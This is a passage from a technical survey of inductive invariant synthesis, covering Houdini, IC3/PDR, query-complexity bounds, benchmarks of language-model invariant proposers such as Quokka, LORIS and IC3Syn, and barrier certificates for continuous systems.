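The predicate "x < 700" passes round 2 only because "x < 10" is still in the conjunction. Once "x < 10" is deleted, larger numbers satisfy the conjunction and "x < 700" fails too. Each failed round deletes at least one predicate, so a search that starts with n predicates takes at most n + 1 rounds, as Neider and colleagues point out. For 300 predicates, the limit is 301 rounds, although there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible conjunctions.

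Houdini's result is the strongest inductive conjunction that the list allows. If a set of predicates from the list has an inductive conjunction, Houdini never deletes any of them. They are all true in the initial states, and if the checker returns a step from s to t, then s satisfies all of them, so t does too. The final conjunction therefore includes every such set, and if any of these sets excludes the bad states, so does the final conjunction.

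A failure therefore proves that no conjunction of the listed predicates is a safety invariant. Without the remainder predicate, for example, Houdini would end with "x > 0", which contains 700. This would rule out all 32 conjunctions of the other five predicates as safety invariants, but it would not prove that the counter is unsafe.

Adding more complex predicates to the list partly gets round the restriction to conjunctions. In Boolean systems, a literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is one or more literals joined by "or". Feldman and colleagues note that if every clause of the invariant has at most k literals, for some fixed k, one can list all such clauses as predicates and run Houdini. But the list grows quickly with k. For 100 variables, there are 20,000 clauses with one or two literals and almost 1.3 million with exactly three.

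The predicates can also come from an unreliable source. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) adapts Houdini to conditions written by a language model. The procedure removes conditions with syntax errors and then those that fail the proof obligations, until the remaining conditions are sufficient or no more can be removed. Wrong suggestions add rounds but don't cause the procedure to remove correct ones.

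### Better counterexamples and more memory

Houdini is fast because it learns so much from each counterexample. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) asked whether particular kinds of counterexample make more problems solvable when there are infinitely many candidates. In their main model, the target is a set of natural numbers. The proposer receives a stream of examples that eventually includes every member of the target. It may also receive a counterexample, a number that is in its current candidate but not in the target. The proposer succeeds if it settles on the right set after finitely many rounds, even if it can't tell that it has finished. This is simpler than searching for invariants because there is one fixed target and no implication counterexamples.

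They compared three special kinds of counterexample with arbitrary ones, for proposers that can store everything and for proposers with finite memory.

| Counterexamples | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| the smallest one | equally powerful | equally powerful |
| only those below a fixed constant | less powerful | less powerful |
| only those below the largest example so far | less powerful | neither more nor less powerful |

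Giving a proposer the smallest counterexample rather than an arbitrary one may save rounds, but it doesn't change which targets the proposer can eventually find, because the proposer can find the smallest one itself. If it receives the counterexample 50, it can submit each smaller member of its candidate as a one-element set, in increasing order. The first one the checker rejects is the smallest counterexample.

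The arguments for the "less powerful" entries are weaker. For the fixed constant, Jha and Seshia use sets of the form "all numbers above i" and argue that small counterexamples can't distinguish them when i is large. But the stream of examples eventually includes the smallest member, which identifies the set without any counterexamples. For the other bound, they use sets of the form "all numbers up to i", which have the same problem because the largest member identifies the set. The conclusions may still be true, but these examples don't establish them.

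Their most surprising claim is that a proposer with finite memory can sometimes benefit from a restricted checker. If the checker returns only counterexamples below the largest example so far, its answers indicate roughly how large that example was. The proposer can submit numbers already known to be wrong, such as 9, 27 and 81, and see which ones the checker rejects. This gives it an upper limit for the examples it no longer stores, and it can then test the possibilities below that limit one at a time. The advantage depends on a strict memory limit, because a proposer that could store one more number could record the largest example.

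For finite sets of candidates, Jha and Seshia proved that solving the problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard. They also gave a lower bound on the number of examples, the teaching dimension, which is the number of labelled examples a perfectly helpful teacher would need to identify the hardest target. Suppose the candidates are the empty set and n different sets with one member each. To identify the empty set, the teacher has to rule out each of the n members separately, so n + 1 candidates require n examples. A search that is guaranteed to end may therefore still need nearly as many checks as there are candidates, unless the candidates have a structure like Houdini's conjunctions.

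### IC3: building an invariant clause by clause

So far the proposer has always submitted a complete candidate. IC3, the hardware-verification algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, instead asks the checker about individual clauses. Its other name is property-directed reachability, or PDR. Feldman and colleagues describe how it works. The algorithm maintains a series of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames, with four properties:

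- F₀ contains the initial states.
- Each frame is contained in the next.
- Every step from a state in one frame leads to a state in the next.
- No frame contains a bad state.

Frame Fⱼ contains every state the system can reach in at most j steps, and usually others. If two neighbouring frames are equal, no step leads out of that set, so it is an inductive invariant that proves safety. In a system with finitely many states, the frames can't keep growing forever, so the algorithm eventually finds two equal frames or a real run to a bad state.

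In one example, a three-bit number starts at 0, increases by 2 at each step, returns to 0 after 6, and must never be 7. (From 7, it would wrap around to 1.) F₀ contains only 0, and F₁ initially contains every state, including the bad state 7. Only 5 leads to 7, and 5 isn't in F₀, so the system can't reach 7 in one step. IC3 can therefore block 7, which means excluding it from F₁.

Excluding one state at a time would take too long in a large system, so IC3 generalises. The state 7 is the conjunction of three literals, one for each of its set bits (worth 4, 2 and 1). IC3 drops literals one at a time, as long as the remaining conjunction contains no initial state and no state one step from F₀. Here those states are 0 and 2. If IC3 drops the literal for the bit worth 1 and then the one for the bit worth 2, the remaining literal, "the bit worth 4 is set", describes the numbers 4 to 7. Excluding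 these leaves 0, 1, 2 and 3 in F₁.

This was a poor generalisation, because the system reaches 4 in two steps. It does no lasting harm, since the clause applies only to F₁. IC3 cannot push the clause forward into F₂, because the system can step from 2 to 4. To exclude 7 from F₂, the algorithm can drop only the 1-bit, which leaves a clause that blocks 6 and 7.

Blocking 7 in F₃ takes more work, because its predecessor 5 is in F₂, and 5 has a predecessor, 3, in F₁. IC3 first blocks 3 in F₁. This time it can drop every literal except "the 1-bit is set", which removes all odd numbers from F₁. With 3 gone from F₁, IC3 can block 5 in F₂ and then 7 in F₃, each time generalising to all odd numbers. F₃ now consists of the even numbers. The clause "x is even" also holds after every step from F₃, so IC3 pushes it into F₄. F₃ and F₄ are now equal, so the search ends.

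IC3 can often exclude more states by using relative induction. In Gurfinkel's definition, a clause C is inductive relative to a frame F if C is true initially and every step from a state that satisfies both F and C leads to a state that satisfies C. For example, suppose F contains 0, 1, 2 and 3. The clause "x is even" fails a plain test because steps from 1 and 3 reach the odd numbers 3 and 5. Relative induction ignores those steps because they start from odd numbers. The even numbers in F lead only to even numbers, so the clause is inductive relative to F.

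### How many queries are necessary?

Deciding whether a short invariant exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A typical problem in this class asks whether some k-bit string y makes a formula φ(y, x) true for every k-bit string x. The invariant problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because one can guess a short invariant and check it with a Boolean solver.

To show that the problem is as hard as any other in its class, Feldman and colleagues turn φ into a system that goes through the values of y in order, trying every x for each. If no y works for every x, the system enters a bad state, so it is safe exactly when a suitable y exists. In that case it also has a short invariant, with at most 2k + 1 clauses over 2k + 3 variables.

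The same systems show how much information a search needs. In the paper's black-box model, an algorithm is given the initial and bad states but not the step relation. It can only choose two conditions α and β and query whether every step from a state satisfying α leads to a state satisfying β. IC3 uses the step relation only through such queries. The algorithm may use unlimited computing power, and only its queries count.

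Even so, the algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Suppose φ is hidden, and each query is answered "no" whenever some φ that fits the earlier answers allows it. A single offending step justifies a "no", and that step depends on the value of φ for at most one pair (y, x). A "yes" reveals nothing new, because it is given only when every φ that fits the earlier answers requires it. After fewer than 2ᵏ queries, the algorithm has still learnt nothing about φ for some y, so φ may be true for all x with that y, and the system may be safe. But every y also has some x for which the value of φ is still unknown and may be false, so the system may also be unsafe. With k = 50, the system has only 103 variables, but the algorithm needs more than 10¹⁵ queries.

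The bound applies to any rule for generalising from counterexamples. Feldman and colleagues call this surprising, because there are only exponentially many short candidates. If each query could rule out half of the remaining candidates, a polynomial number of queries would be enough.

### Testing clauses can be exponentially cheaper than testing candidates

On some systems, however, IC3's kind of query makes an enormous difference. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with their n-bit number that grows by even amounts and so never has all its bits equal to 1. Fixed bits c₁, …, cₙ, exactly one of which is 1, determine the order of the number's bits x₁, …, xₙ. If cᵢ is 1, then xᵢ is the last bit, and the order of the other bits rotates accordingly. The invariant has n clauses, one for each i, stating that if cᵢ is 1, then xᵢ is 0.

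A search that excludes one state at a time must exclude every odd number for each of the n settings, or n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. PDR-1, a simplified IC3 with a single frame, starts with the same counterexamples but drops literals as long as no state reachable in at most one step satisfies the rest. From a state in which c₁ and x₁ are both 1, it can drop everything except those two literals, since the system never reaches an odd number. This gives the first clause of the invariant. PDR-1 finds all n clauses in n² queries. For n = 64, that is 4,096 queries, whereas the first search would have to exclude about 6 × 10²⁰ states.

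PDR-1 succeeds here because the input can be any even number, so every reachable state is at most one step from the start. A one-step test therefore gives the right answer for any number of steps. Feldman and colleagues generalise the example to a class of systems that allow every step their invariant permits. They prove that PDR-1 needs polynomially many queries on this class, while any method that tests only complete candidates needs exponentially many.

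The extra steps help PDR-1 but not a method that tests complete candidates, because for such a method they only add to the counterexamples the checker can return. Suppose the method works on a system with all the permitted steps, whichever counterexamples the checker returns. If some steps are removed, every counterexample the checker can still return is one it could have returned before, so the method must still work. It would therefore solve the systems that hide φ, which no black-box method can do with fewer than exponentially many queries.

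This covers the ICE proposers, which test complete candidates and learn from implication counterexamples. The proof assumes the worst system in the class and the least helpful valid counterexamples, so it doesn't rule out a lucky guess on a particular system, or a faster search with a checker that returns more helpful counterexamples. Feldman and colleagues also show that, for some classes of formulas, learning from implications takes exponentially many queries while learning from labelled states does not. A checker that returns an implication because it can't justify a label may therefore make the search much longer.

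The good result for PDR-1 doesn't extend to IC3 in general. In the three-bit number example, a single frame could have excluded 4, which the system reaches. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) explains part of how the full algorithm generalises but leaves a proof of its efficiency to future work. There has been more progress on a related method, which builds candidates from proofs that no bad state is reachable within a limited number of steps. *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (2022) discusses the fence condition, a property of systems and their invariants that guarantees one such algorithm will succeed.

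### Proposers that read the program

These query bounds don't apply to a proposer that reads the program. In the rotating-bits example, a function in the code computes a + 2·b. Anyone who reads that line can guess that the number stays even, and three solver calls can then confirm the invariant. A language model that receives the source code is also outside the black-box model. Feldman and colleagues suggest studying algorithms that use the text of the step relation as well as queries.

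The Σ₂ᵖ result does apply to such proposers, because it concerns algorithms that receive the full description of the system. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely, no efficient algorithm can decide for every system whether a short invariant exists. But this too is a worst-case result, and the systems in the proof encode arbitrary logical formulas. Programmers usually have some reason to think their code is safe, and a proposer that can find that reason in the code may need very few guesses.

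## How well do language models propose invariants for programs and protocols?

A language model reads the program's text, so it can propose a remainder condition or a polynomial that nobody listed beforehand. It is often wrong, and unlike the proposers described so far, it may suggest a candidate that fails on a counterexample it has already received. With a sound checker, such mistakes waste time but can't produce a false proof. Experiments are needed to determine how often a model finds a working invariant and whether it finds any that conventional tools miss.

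### History: from Daikon to language models

Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues described in 2007, runs a program, records the values of its variables and reports conditions that held in every recorded run, though other runs may violate them. From 2018, researchers trained neural networks to propose invariants. Code2Inv used reinforcement learning with feedback from a theorem prover, and CLN2INV made logical formulas differentiable so that it could fit them to recorded values. In 2023, Pei and colleagues published the first systematic test of language models, which compared the models' invariants with Daikon's. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, object that Daikon's conditions may be false, and that comparing formulas can reject a ≥ 1 because Daikon reported a > 0, although the two are equivalent for integers. Most later tools use a solver to check the model's output.

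*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several generations of tools on the same 367 problems, with ten minutes for each. The three tools based on language models all used DeepSeek V3.2.

| Tool | Source of candidates | 133 oldest problems | 180 newer problems | 54 newest problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Inv | trained network | 106 | 85 | 4 | 195 |
| CLN2INV | trained network | 120 | 94 | 2 | 216 |
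| ICE-DT-Interval | decision trees | 128 | 123 | 12 | 263 |
| LaM4Inv | language model | 111 | 163 | 18 | 292 |
| Clause2Inv | language model | 119 | 170 | 22 | 311 |
| LimICE | language model and decision trees | 133 | 179 | 37 | 349 |

A decision-tree learner that works only with states did better than two of the three language-model tools on the oldest problems. The language models did better than it on the newer and harder ones.

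### Quokka: one guess and two queries

Quokka asks a language model for a single guess. The model receives a C program with numbered lines and a list of its loops. It picks one loop and writes a condition q that should be true whenever execution reaches the start of that loop. The checker is UAutomizer, an established verifier for C programs, which also searches for invariants of its own. It works on two queries at the same time:

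1. Is q true every time execution reaches that point?
2. Assuming q at that point, does the program's assertion hold?

For the second query, Quokka inserts a statement that stops any execution in which q is false. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with the counter's invariant, where q is "x % 7 == 3" and the assertion is "x != 700".

UAutomizer answers each query with "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". If UAutomizer refutes the assertion in the second query, Quokka returns "refuted". If UAutomizer proves q in the first query, Quokka returns the answer to the second. Otherwise, Quokka returns "unknown".

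The soundness theorem for Quokka assumes only that UAutomizer is correct whenever it answers "proved" or "refuted". If Quokka returns "proved", then q is true in every execution, so the inserted statement stops none of them and the second query covered the whole program. If Quokka returns "refuted", then some execution violates the assertion even with the inserted statement in place. That statement can only remove executions, so the original program has the same faulty execution, whether or not q is true.

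The candidate "false" shows why the first query is necessary. It stops every execution that reaches the loop, so an assertion after the loop holds trivially. The first query refutes the candidate, and the result is "unknown".

Unlike the loop described so far, Quokka gives the model no counterexample and no second try. It also requires q only to be true, not inductive, because UAutomizer can look for any further conditions needed to prove q.

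Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 programs with loops from SV-COMP, a competition for software verifiers. The programs average 52 lines, compared with 18 to 25 in earlier test sets, and include multiple loops, functions, arrays and pointers. An invariant counted as verified if UAutomizer proved it within 1.2 times the time it took on the original program.

| Model and set-up | Verified invariants | Extra programs solved, 60 s limit | Extra programs solved, 500 s limit | Mean time, 500 s limit |
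|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 | 310 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 | 119 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 | 105 s |
| GPT-5.2, two examples in the prompt | 764 | 20 | 2 | 76 s |
| GPT-5.2, best of eight guesses | not reported | 25 | 3 | 144 s |

GPT-5.2 produced a verified invariant for 82% of the programs. With a limit of 60 seconds, however, it solved only 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone in the same time, and with a limit of 500 seconds it solved one.

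In the best-of-eight set-up, the model writes eight candidates, UAutomizer runs all sixteen queries in parallel, and the fastest successful candidate counts. This succeeds on a few more programs but raises the mean time. The gains stop beyond eight candidates, which Wei and colleagues attribute to competition for processors and memory. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step before answering reduced its verified invariants to 639.

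Wei and colleagues conclude that the models help little with the hardest programs. This is partly a result of their benchmark. They wanted to measure speed, so they chose mostly programs that UAutomizer can solve within its time limit, which left few unsolved programs that the models could help solve within 500 seconds.

A better test of whether models add anything new is a set of 47 programs that UAutomizer cannot solve in ten minutes. The set comes from LEMUR, an earlier verifier based on a language model. When a proof takes too long, LEMUR prompts the model for further invariants, and proving one of these can require more invariants in turn. Within a minute, Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 20 of the programs and LEMUR with the same model solved 9. Within 500 seconds, Quokka solved 24 and LEMUR solved 20. So a single hint from a model can be enough to solve a program on which a leading solver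 fails.

The results also depend heavily on the checker. Without any language model, UAutomizer solved 299 of the 316 problems collected for LaM4Inv within ten seconds. LaM4Inv solved 144 in that time and needed ten minutes to reach 299. On 469 programs from the test set of Loopy, which filters a model's suggestions with a version of Houdini, UAutomizer solved 413 in ten minutes and Loopy solved 403. A high score for a language-model tool on such programs is therefore weak evidence that the model adds anything to conventional verification.

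### Why a true invariant can be useless

Wei and colleagues read through 50 randomly chosen cases in which Quokka had run out of time. Only seven of the invariants were false. The other cases were:

- 19 in which the model had copied the assertion, and 4 in which it had nearly done so
- 9 with a trivial condition, such as a simple bound on a variable
- 6 in which the invariant was true but the program's assertion was false
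- 5 with a strong invariant on which the solver still ran out of time.

If the proposed invariant is a copy of the assertion, the second query is trivial because UAutomizer assumes exactly what it has to prove. But the first query is then the original problem, and Quokka has to wait for both. For the assertion y² − 2x + y = 0, one model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation solved for x and so no more useful than a literal copy.

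A weak condition can be true and easy to prove yet leave the second query no easier than the original problem. For the counter, "x > 0" is such a condition, because 700 satisfies it. A useful invariant, such as the remainder condition, splits the problem into two queries that are each easier than the original.

The solver can fail to prove even a simple invariant. In one program, c and y both start at 0 and increase by 1 in each pass of the loop, so c = y follows by a one-line induction. The loop also sums fifth powers of y and contains an assertion with sixth powers, and UAutomizer could not prove c = y within the time limit.

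*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether a model's invariants are true and whether they speed up verification. On 123 tasks for which UAutomizer alone needs more than 15 seconds, GPT-5.2's invariants were true in 72% of tasks and made verification faster in 37%.

### LORIS: checking the model's own argument

Li and colleagues built LORIS, which gives the model a great deal of feedback, whereas Quokka gives it none. They illustrate LORIS with the C program described earlier, in which the variable a goes up or down by 1 in each of m passes and must end between −m and m. GPT-4o proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j ≥ 1 and that m > 0, where j is the loop counter. It left out the upper limit j ≤ m + 1, which the proof needs.

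Li and colleagues first told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient. It replaced the first one with the assertion itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m, which is not inductive. LORIS instead looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning:

1. Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, checks each proof obligation for the proposed invariants separately. If all pass, the work is done.
2. If some fail, LORIS picks one and asks the model to prove it step by step in ordinary language.
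3. A separate session with the same model translates each step into implications between simple formulas.
4. The SMT solver Z3 tests every implication. LORIS also checks whether the premise follows from what the argument has established up to that point.
5. The model receives the faulty steps, with the reason each one fails, and proposes new invariants.

In the example, the model inferred that j > m when the loop ends, substituted m + 1 for j, and concluded that a lies between −m and m. Z3 rejected the implication from j > m to j = m + 1, since j could also be m + 2. After LORIS flagged this step, the model added j ≤ m + 1 and kept its correct invariants unchanged. Frama-C then accepted the result.

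LORIS keeps the conclusion of a faulty step as an assumption for later steps, so one early mistake doesn't make the rest of the argument look wrong. A single round can therefore uncover several independent errors.

The translation in step 3 is unreliable. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 (83.3%) correct. A bad translation can lead the model to try to fix an error it never made, or can hide a real one. It can't cause LORIS to accept a false invariant, because Frama-C checks the invariants without using the argument.

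The main test used 460 C programs with one loop each. Each tool ran five times on every program, with a limit of ten minutes and 150,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per run. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 programs in at least one run, and 93.1% of all its runs succeeded. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, which return counterexamples to the model and assemble an invariant from pieces of its answers, solved 414 and 409 programs, each with a success rate of about 85%. A successful LORIS run took 56 seconds and cost about four US cents on average, while Clause2Inv took 12 seconds.

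Of the 445 programs, GPT-4.1 solved 305 on the first attempt in at least one run and the other 140 only after feedback. Retries alone can increase the number of programs solved, but five independent first attempts had failed on each of those 140, which suggests that the feedback helped more than a few fresh guesses would have. Weaker models relied more on feedback. For example, 62% of GPT-4o-mini's successful runs needed at least one round, compared with 41% of GPT-4.1's.

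The largest part of the test set, 313 programs, comes from the LaM4Inv collection. UAutomizer, a conventional verifier, solves nearly all of that collection in seconds, so the results above don't show that LORIS can do what conventional verifiers can't. Li and colleagues also tested LORIS on 50 programs with non-linear properties, such as products of variables. It solved 45 with GPT-4.1 and 47 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

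Two of its failures show the limits of this kind of feedback. In one program, a branch that changes the sign of y can never run because its conditions contradict two facts about the whole loop, y ≤ 100x and z = 10w. The model assumed that the branch could run and wrote invariants for negative y. LORIS corrected individual steps of the model's reasoning, and the model kept improving its treatment of a case that never occurs.

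In the other program, the variable `flag` determines which of two courses the loop takes. The model proposed `j = 2k + 2 or k = 0`, which is true but not inductive, because it doesn't record which course goes with which value of `flag`. After feedback, the model either weakened the condition to a statement about remainders on division by 4 or deleted it, when it should have strengthened the condition by adding `flag`.

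### IC3Syn: one bad state at a time

Invariants for distributed protocols are usually conjunctions of many clauses, often about all nodes or all groups of nodes. A model that writes the whole conjunction at once has to get every clause right.

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty using two-phase commit, a protocol by which several computers agree whether to carry out or abandon a transaction. Each node votes yes or no. A coordinator sends a commit signal if all have voted yes, and an abort signal if any has voted no or crashed. The safety property has three parts: no node commits while another aborts, a node commits only if all voted yes, and a node aborts only if a flag records a "no" vote or a crash. This property is not inductive because it allows a state in which a node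 has received an abort signal but the flag is not set. When that node aborts in the next step, it violates the third part.

Cao and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant and returned a counterexample after each failure. The model made 44 attempts before its time ran out. Each candidate had between 13 and 26 clauses. Many of the clauses were correct, but some were too strong. For example, the model kept writing that if an abort signal has been issued, at least one node did not vote yes. That is false, because a node can vote yes and then crash. Each counterexample refuted the conjunction without identifying the faulty clause, and the model went back and forth between similar versions.

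Their tool IC3Syn lets the IC3 algorithm divide up the work. Cao and colleagues' protocols are in TLA+, a specification language whose states contain sets and functions, so IC3 can't generalise from a bad state by dropping literals. IC3Syn asks a language model for the clause instead:

1. Apalache, a checker that uses an SMT solver, looks for a state in the latest frame from which one step violates the safety property. It then traces predecessors back through the earlier frames. If the trace reaches an initial state, the protocol is unsafe.
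2. If it reaches a state with no predecessor, IC3Syn first looks for a clause from earlier rounds that excludes this state. If it has none, it sends the model the protocol, the current bad states and a record of which earlier clauses failed and where. The model proposes 10 to 15 clauses.
3. TLC, a checker that lists all reachable states of a small version of the protocol, discards every clause that some reachable state violates. It ranks the others by how many bad states they exclude.
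4. Apalache checks that the chosen clause is true initially and inductive relative to the frame. Only then does the clause enter the frame.

The rest of the search follows ordinary IC3. If the model finds no usable clause, IC3Syn can exclude exactly the bad states found so far. This generalises poorly, but it keeps the search from getting stuck.

For two-phase commit, the first bad state had an abort signal and no flag. The model proposed 15 clauses, and IC3Syn chose "either no node or every node has the abort signal". Of the seven such rounds, two needed a call to the model, and clauses from earlier answers were enough for the other five. After 171 seconds, IC3Syn had an invariant with 11 clauses besides the safety property, and it reduced those 11 clauses to 8.

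Cao and colleagues ran the test on 29 protocols, with ten minutes for most and two hours for the hardest two.

| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO, a version of IC3 without a language model | 26 of 29 |
| Endive, which needs a hand-made list of predicates | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone, with counterexamples | 23 of 29 |

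The weaker model inside the IC3 loop solved more protocols than the stronger model outside it. But IC3Syn is slow on easy protocols. IC3PO often finished in a few seconds where IC3Syn took a minute or more, and Claude Opus 4.6 alone took 11 seconds to solve a consensus protocol that took IC3Syn 383 seconds. IC3Syn's main contribution is solving three hard protocols that none of the conventional tools in the comparison solved.

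One of the three is MongoLoglessDynamicRaft, which models how the database MongoDB keeps copies of its data consistent while servers join and leave. Its safety property is that each numbered term has at most one primary server. IC3Syn found 15 clauses in 75 minutes, starting with clauses about single servers. The hardest clauses require every group of a certain kind to contain a suitable member. For example, for any two servers s and t, every quorum of s must contain a server that has reached at least the term of t or holds a newer member list than s does. A quorum of s is a group of servers large enough to take decisions under the member list that s holds. A bad state shows only a few particular servers, so the model has to infer such a rule from the protocol's text.

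### From a few nodes to any number

The checks inside IC3Syn's loop cover only small versions of a protocol with a fixed number of nodes, so an invariant that passes them may fail in a larger network. For example, any two groups of two nodes must share a member when there are only three nodes, but not when there are four. A clause that relies on this overlap could pass every check for three nodes and fail for four.

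Cao and colleagues used TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+, to check IC3Syn's invariants for networks of any size. Somebody has to write a proof, which TLAPS then checks step by step. TLAPS confirmed that the invariants are inductive for all 29 protocols.

Language-model agents wrote most of these proofs. For MongoLoglessDynamicRaft, Cao and colleagues first used Apalache to test which clauses the invariant didn't need, and removed 8 of the 15. An agent then divided the proof into parts, one for each clause and each action of the protocol. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked through the unproved parts until none remained. The finished proof has more than 3,000 lines, none written by a human, although people occasionally intervened. Proof writing is not yet an automated part of IC3Syn.

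The agents are also untrusted. They propose proofs, and TLAPS checks them. The guarantee for networks of any size therefore doesn't depend on Apalache or TLC. If either had wrongly passed a clause, that clause would have failed its proof obligation in TLAPS. The finite checks were a quick way to find an invariant worth proving.

### Which feedback helps a model

Language models use counterexamples much less effectively than decision-tree learners do. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, tested GPT-4o and Mistral-large on 210 problems. With instructions and worked examples in the prompt, the models found a valid invariant for up to 78% of the problems. When given a failed invariant and Z3's account of the failure, including variable values, they repaired the invariant in at most 16% of cases. These are older models, but the 44 failed attempts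 by Claude Opus 4.6 follow the same pattern.

LORIS and IC3Syn work around this weakness differently. LORIS converts a failed obligation into a statement about the model's own argument, such as "j > m does not imply j = m + 1". IC3Syn still shows the model concrete states but gives it the smaller task of excluding a few given states. It checks each clause separately, so it can always identify which one failed.

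LimICE builds the invariant from lemmas, each of which must be inductive relative to the lemmas before it, as in IC3. The model only suggests simple conditions, and a search program combines them into lemmas that fit the counterexamples. If the model produces no new conditions, LimICE prompts it to explain why the lemmas found so far don't yet prove the assertion. If that fails too, a decision-tree learner works on the remaining counterexamples. Fan and colleagues consider language models poorly suited to fitting a large set of counterexamples, so LimICE leaves that to the other components. This makes the choice of model less important. LimICE solved 326 of the 367 linear problems with a 7-billion-parameter model and 349 with DeepSeek V3.2.

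Programs with several loops have several unknown invariants, so a failed check does not identify which one to repair. *InvWeaver* (2026) describes a graph that records which loops' invariants depend on one another, so that the model can repair linked invariants together.

Quokka's results, however, suggest that feedback may not be necessary. Quokka gives the model no feedback, yet with a 60-second limit and one guess from GPT-5.2, it solved 21 programs that UAutomizer had not. LEMUR and Clause2Inv, which query the model repeatedly, each added 13 with the same model. Wei and colleagues argue that elaborate repair becomes unnecessary as models improve.

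The checkers probably explain much of the difference. UAutomizer can complete a proof by itself, so one good hint may be enough, and each further round with the model takes time the solver could have used. Frama-C, as LORIS uses it, and the checks in IC3Syn only test the conditions they receive, so the model must supply every missing clause. The attempt fails if the model omits even one, such as j ≤ m + 1. Precise feedback is therefore much more useful with these checkers.

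### Teaching models to propose better invariants

A verifier such as UAutomizer produces invariants whenever it proves a program, but these invariants make poor training data. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on them, the number of invariants it got right on the 866 programs rose only from 419 to 431.

Pinto and colleagues think the reason is the form of these invariants. In one of their examples, x starts at 0 and y at 100, and each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. UAutomizer's invariant lists 21 separate cases, such as "x is at least 36 and y is at least 36". The equation 5x + 3y = 300 expresses the relationship in one line. A model trained on the long version learns patterns specific to the solver and little about the program.

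The WONDA method first uses fixed rules to remove redundant parts of each formula. A language model then proposes up to four shorter versions of every long invariant. The shorter versions need not be equivalent to the original, because UAutomizer checks each one again with Quokka's two queries. Only invariants that are true and sufficient to prove the assertion enter the training set, which has 7,284 examples.

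On the 123 hard tasks, training Qwen3-4B on the raw invariants lowered its share of well-formed answers from 99% to 81%. Training it on the rewritten invariants raised its share of true invariants from 23% to 44%, and the share that made verification faster from 11% to 25%. After the same training, the larger Qwen3-14B saved as much time as GPT-5.2. When UAutomizer ran alongside either model and the faster result counted, the average time fell from 193 seconds to 163. But no model, in any run, solved more than four of the 20 tasks on which UAutomizer alone had run out of time.

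The strongest models in all these tests were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and AI companies have since released considerably stronger ones. The newest results, from November 2026, are for small models that run on an ordinary computer. To train them, King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, took correct invariants from programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and introduced errors, for instance by dropping a clause or changing < to ≤. If Dafny rejected the altered invariant, they combined the error message, the altered invariant and the correct one into a training example.

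King and Koutavas then tested the models on 472 other Dafny programs. Before training, Gemma-4-E4B found working invariants for 8.1% of them on the first try, and the best version after training reached 50.8%. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 9.3% to 53.6%. Training on invariants with several errors worked better than training on invariants with only one. The training data also included simpler examples in which the model fills in a missing invariant. Adding the damaged invariants to these examples improved the results when the model could revise its answer after an error message from Dafny.

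## How does the method work for physical systems and neural networks?

A program moves in steps, but the temperature of a reactor or the position of a drone changes continuously, so there is no "next state" to check. The state of such a system is a list of real numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A differential equation ẋ = f(x) gives the system's speed and direction at each state, and a trajectory is the path it follows from one starting state. The system is safe if no trajectory from a given initial set reaches a given unsafe set.

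The proposer now has to find a function B of the state, called a barrier certificate. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, state three conditions for it:

1. Initial condition: B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the initial set.
2. Unsafe condition: B(x) < 0 for every x in the unsafe set.
3. Boundary condition: wherever B(x) = 0, B increases along the trajectory.

The invariant is the statement B(x) ≥ 0. The boundary condition replaces the obligation that every step preserves the invariant. By the chain rule, B changes along a trajectory at the rate

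Ḃ(x) = ∂B/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ · fₙ(x),

which mathematicians call the Lie derivative. The formula needs only B and f, so the checker never has to solve the differential equation, and most nonlinear equations have no solution that anyone can write down.

Such a system needs this check only on the boundary, because a trajectory can't jump over the boundary the way the program's counter jumps over 700. If a physical model moves in discrete steps, the condition is the same as for a program, so B(x) ≥ 0 must imply B(x′) ≥ 0 for the next state x′.

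### Why a barrier certificate proves safety

Suppose a trajectory starts in the initial set and reaches an unsafe state at time T. Then B is at least 0 at the start and negative at time T. Let s be the last moment before T at which B is not negative. Since B changes continuously along the trajectory, it equals 0 at s and is negative between s and T. But the boundary condition makes B increase at s, so B is positive just after s. This is a contradiction, so no such trajectory exists.

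The proof requires B to have continuous derivatives. Cao, Song and colleagues also assume that exactly one trajectory starts from each initial state and continues for all future time. If the boundary condition holds only within a limited region, the proof covers a trajectory only until it leaves that region. Like any proof about a model, it applies to the equations, which may not match the real machine.

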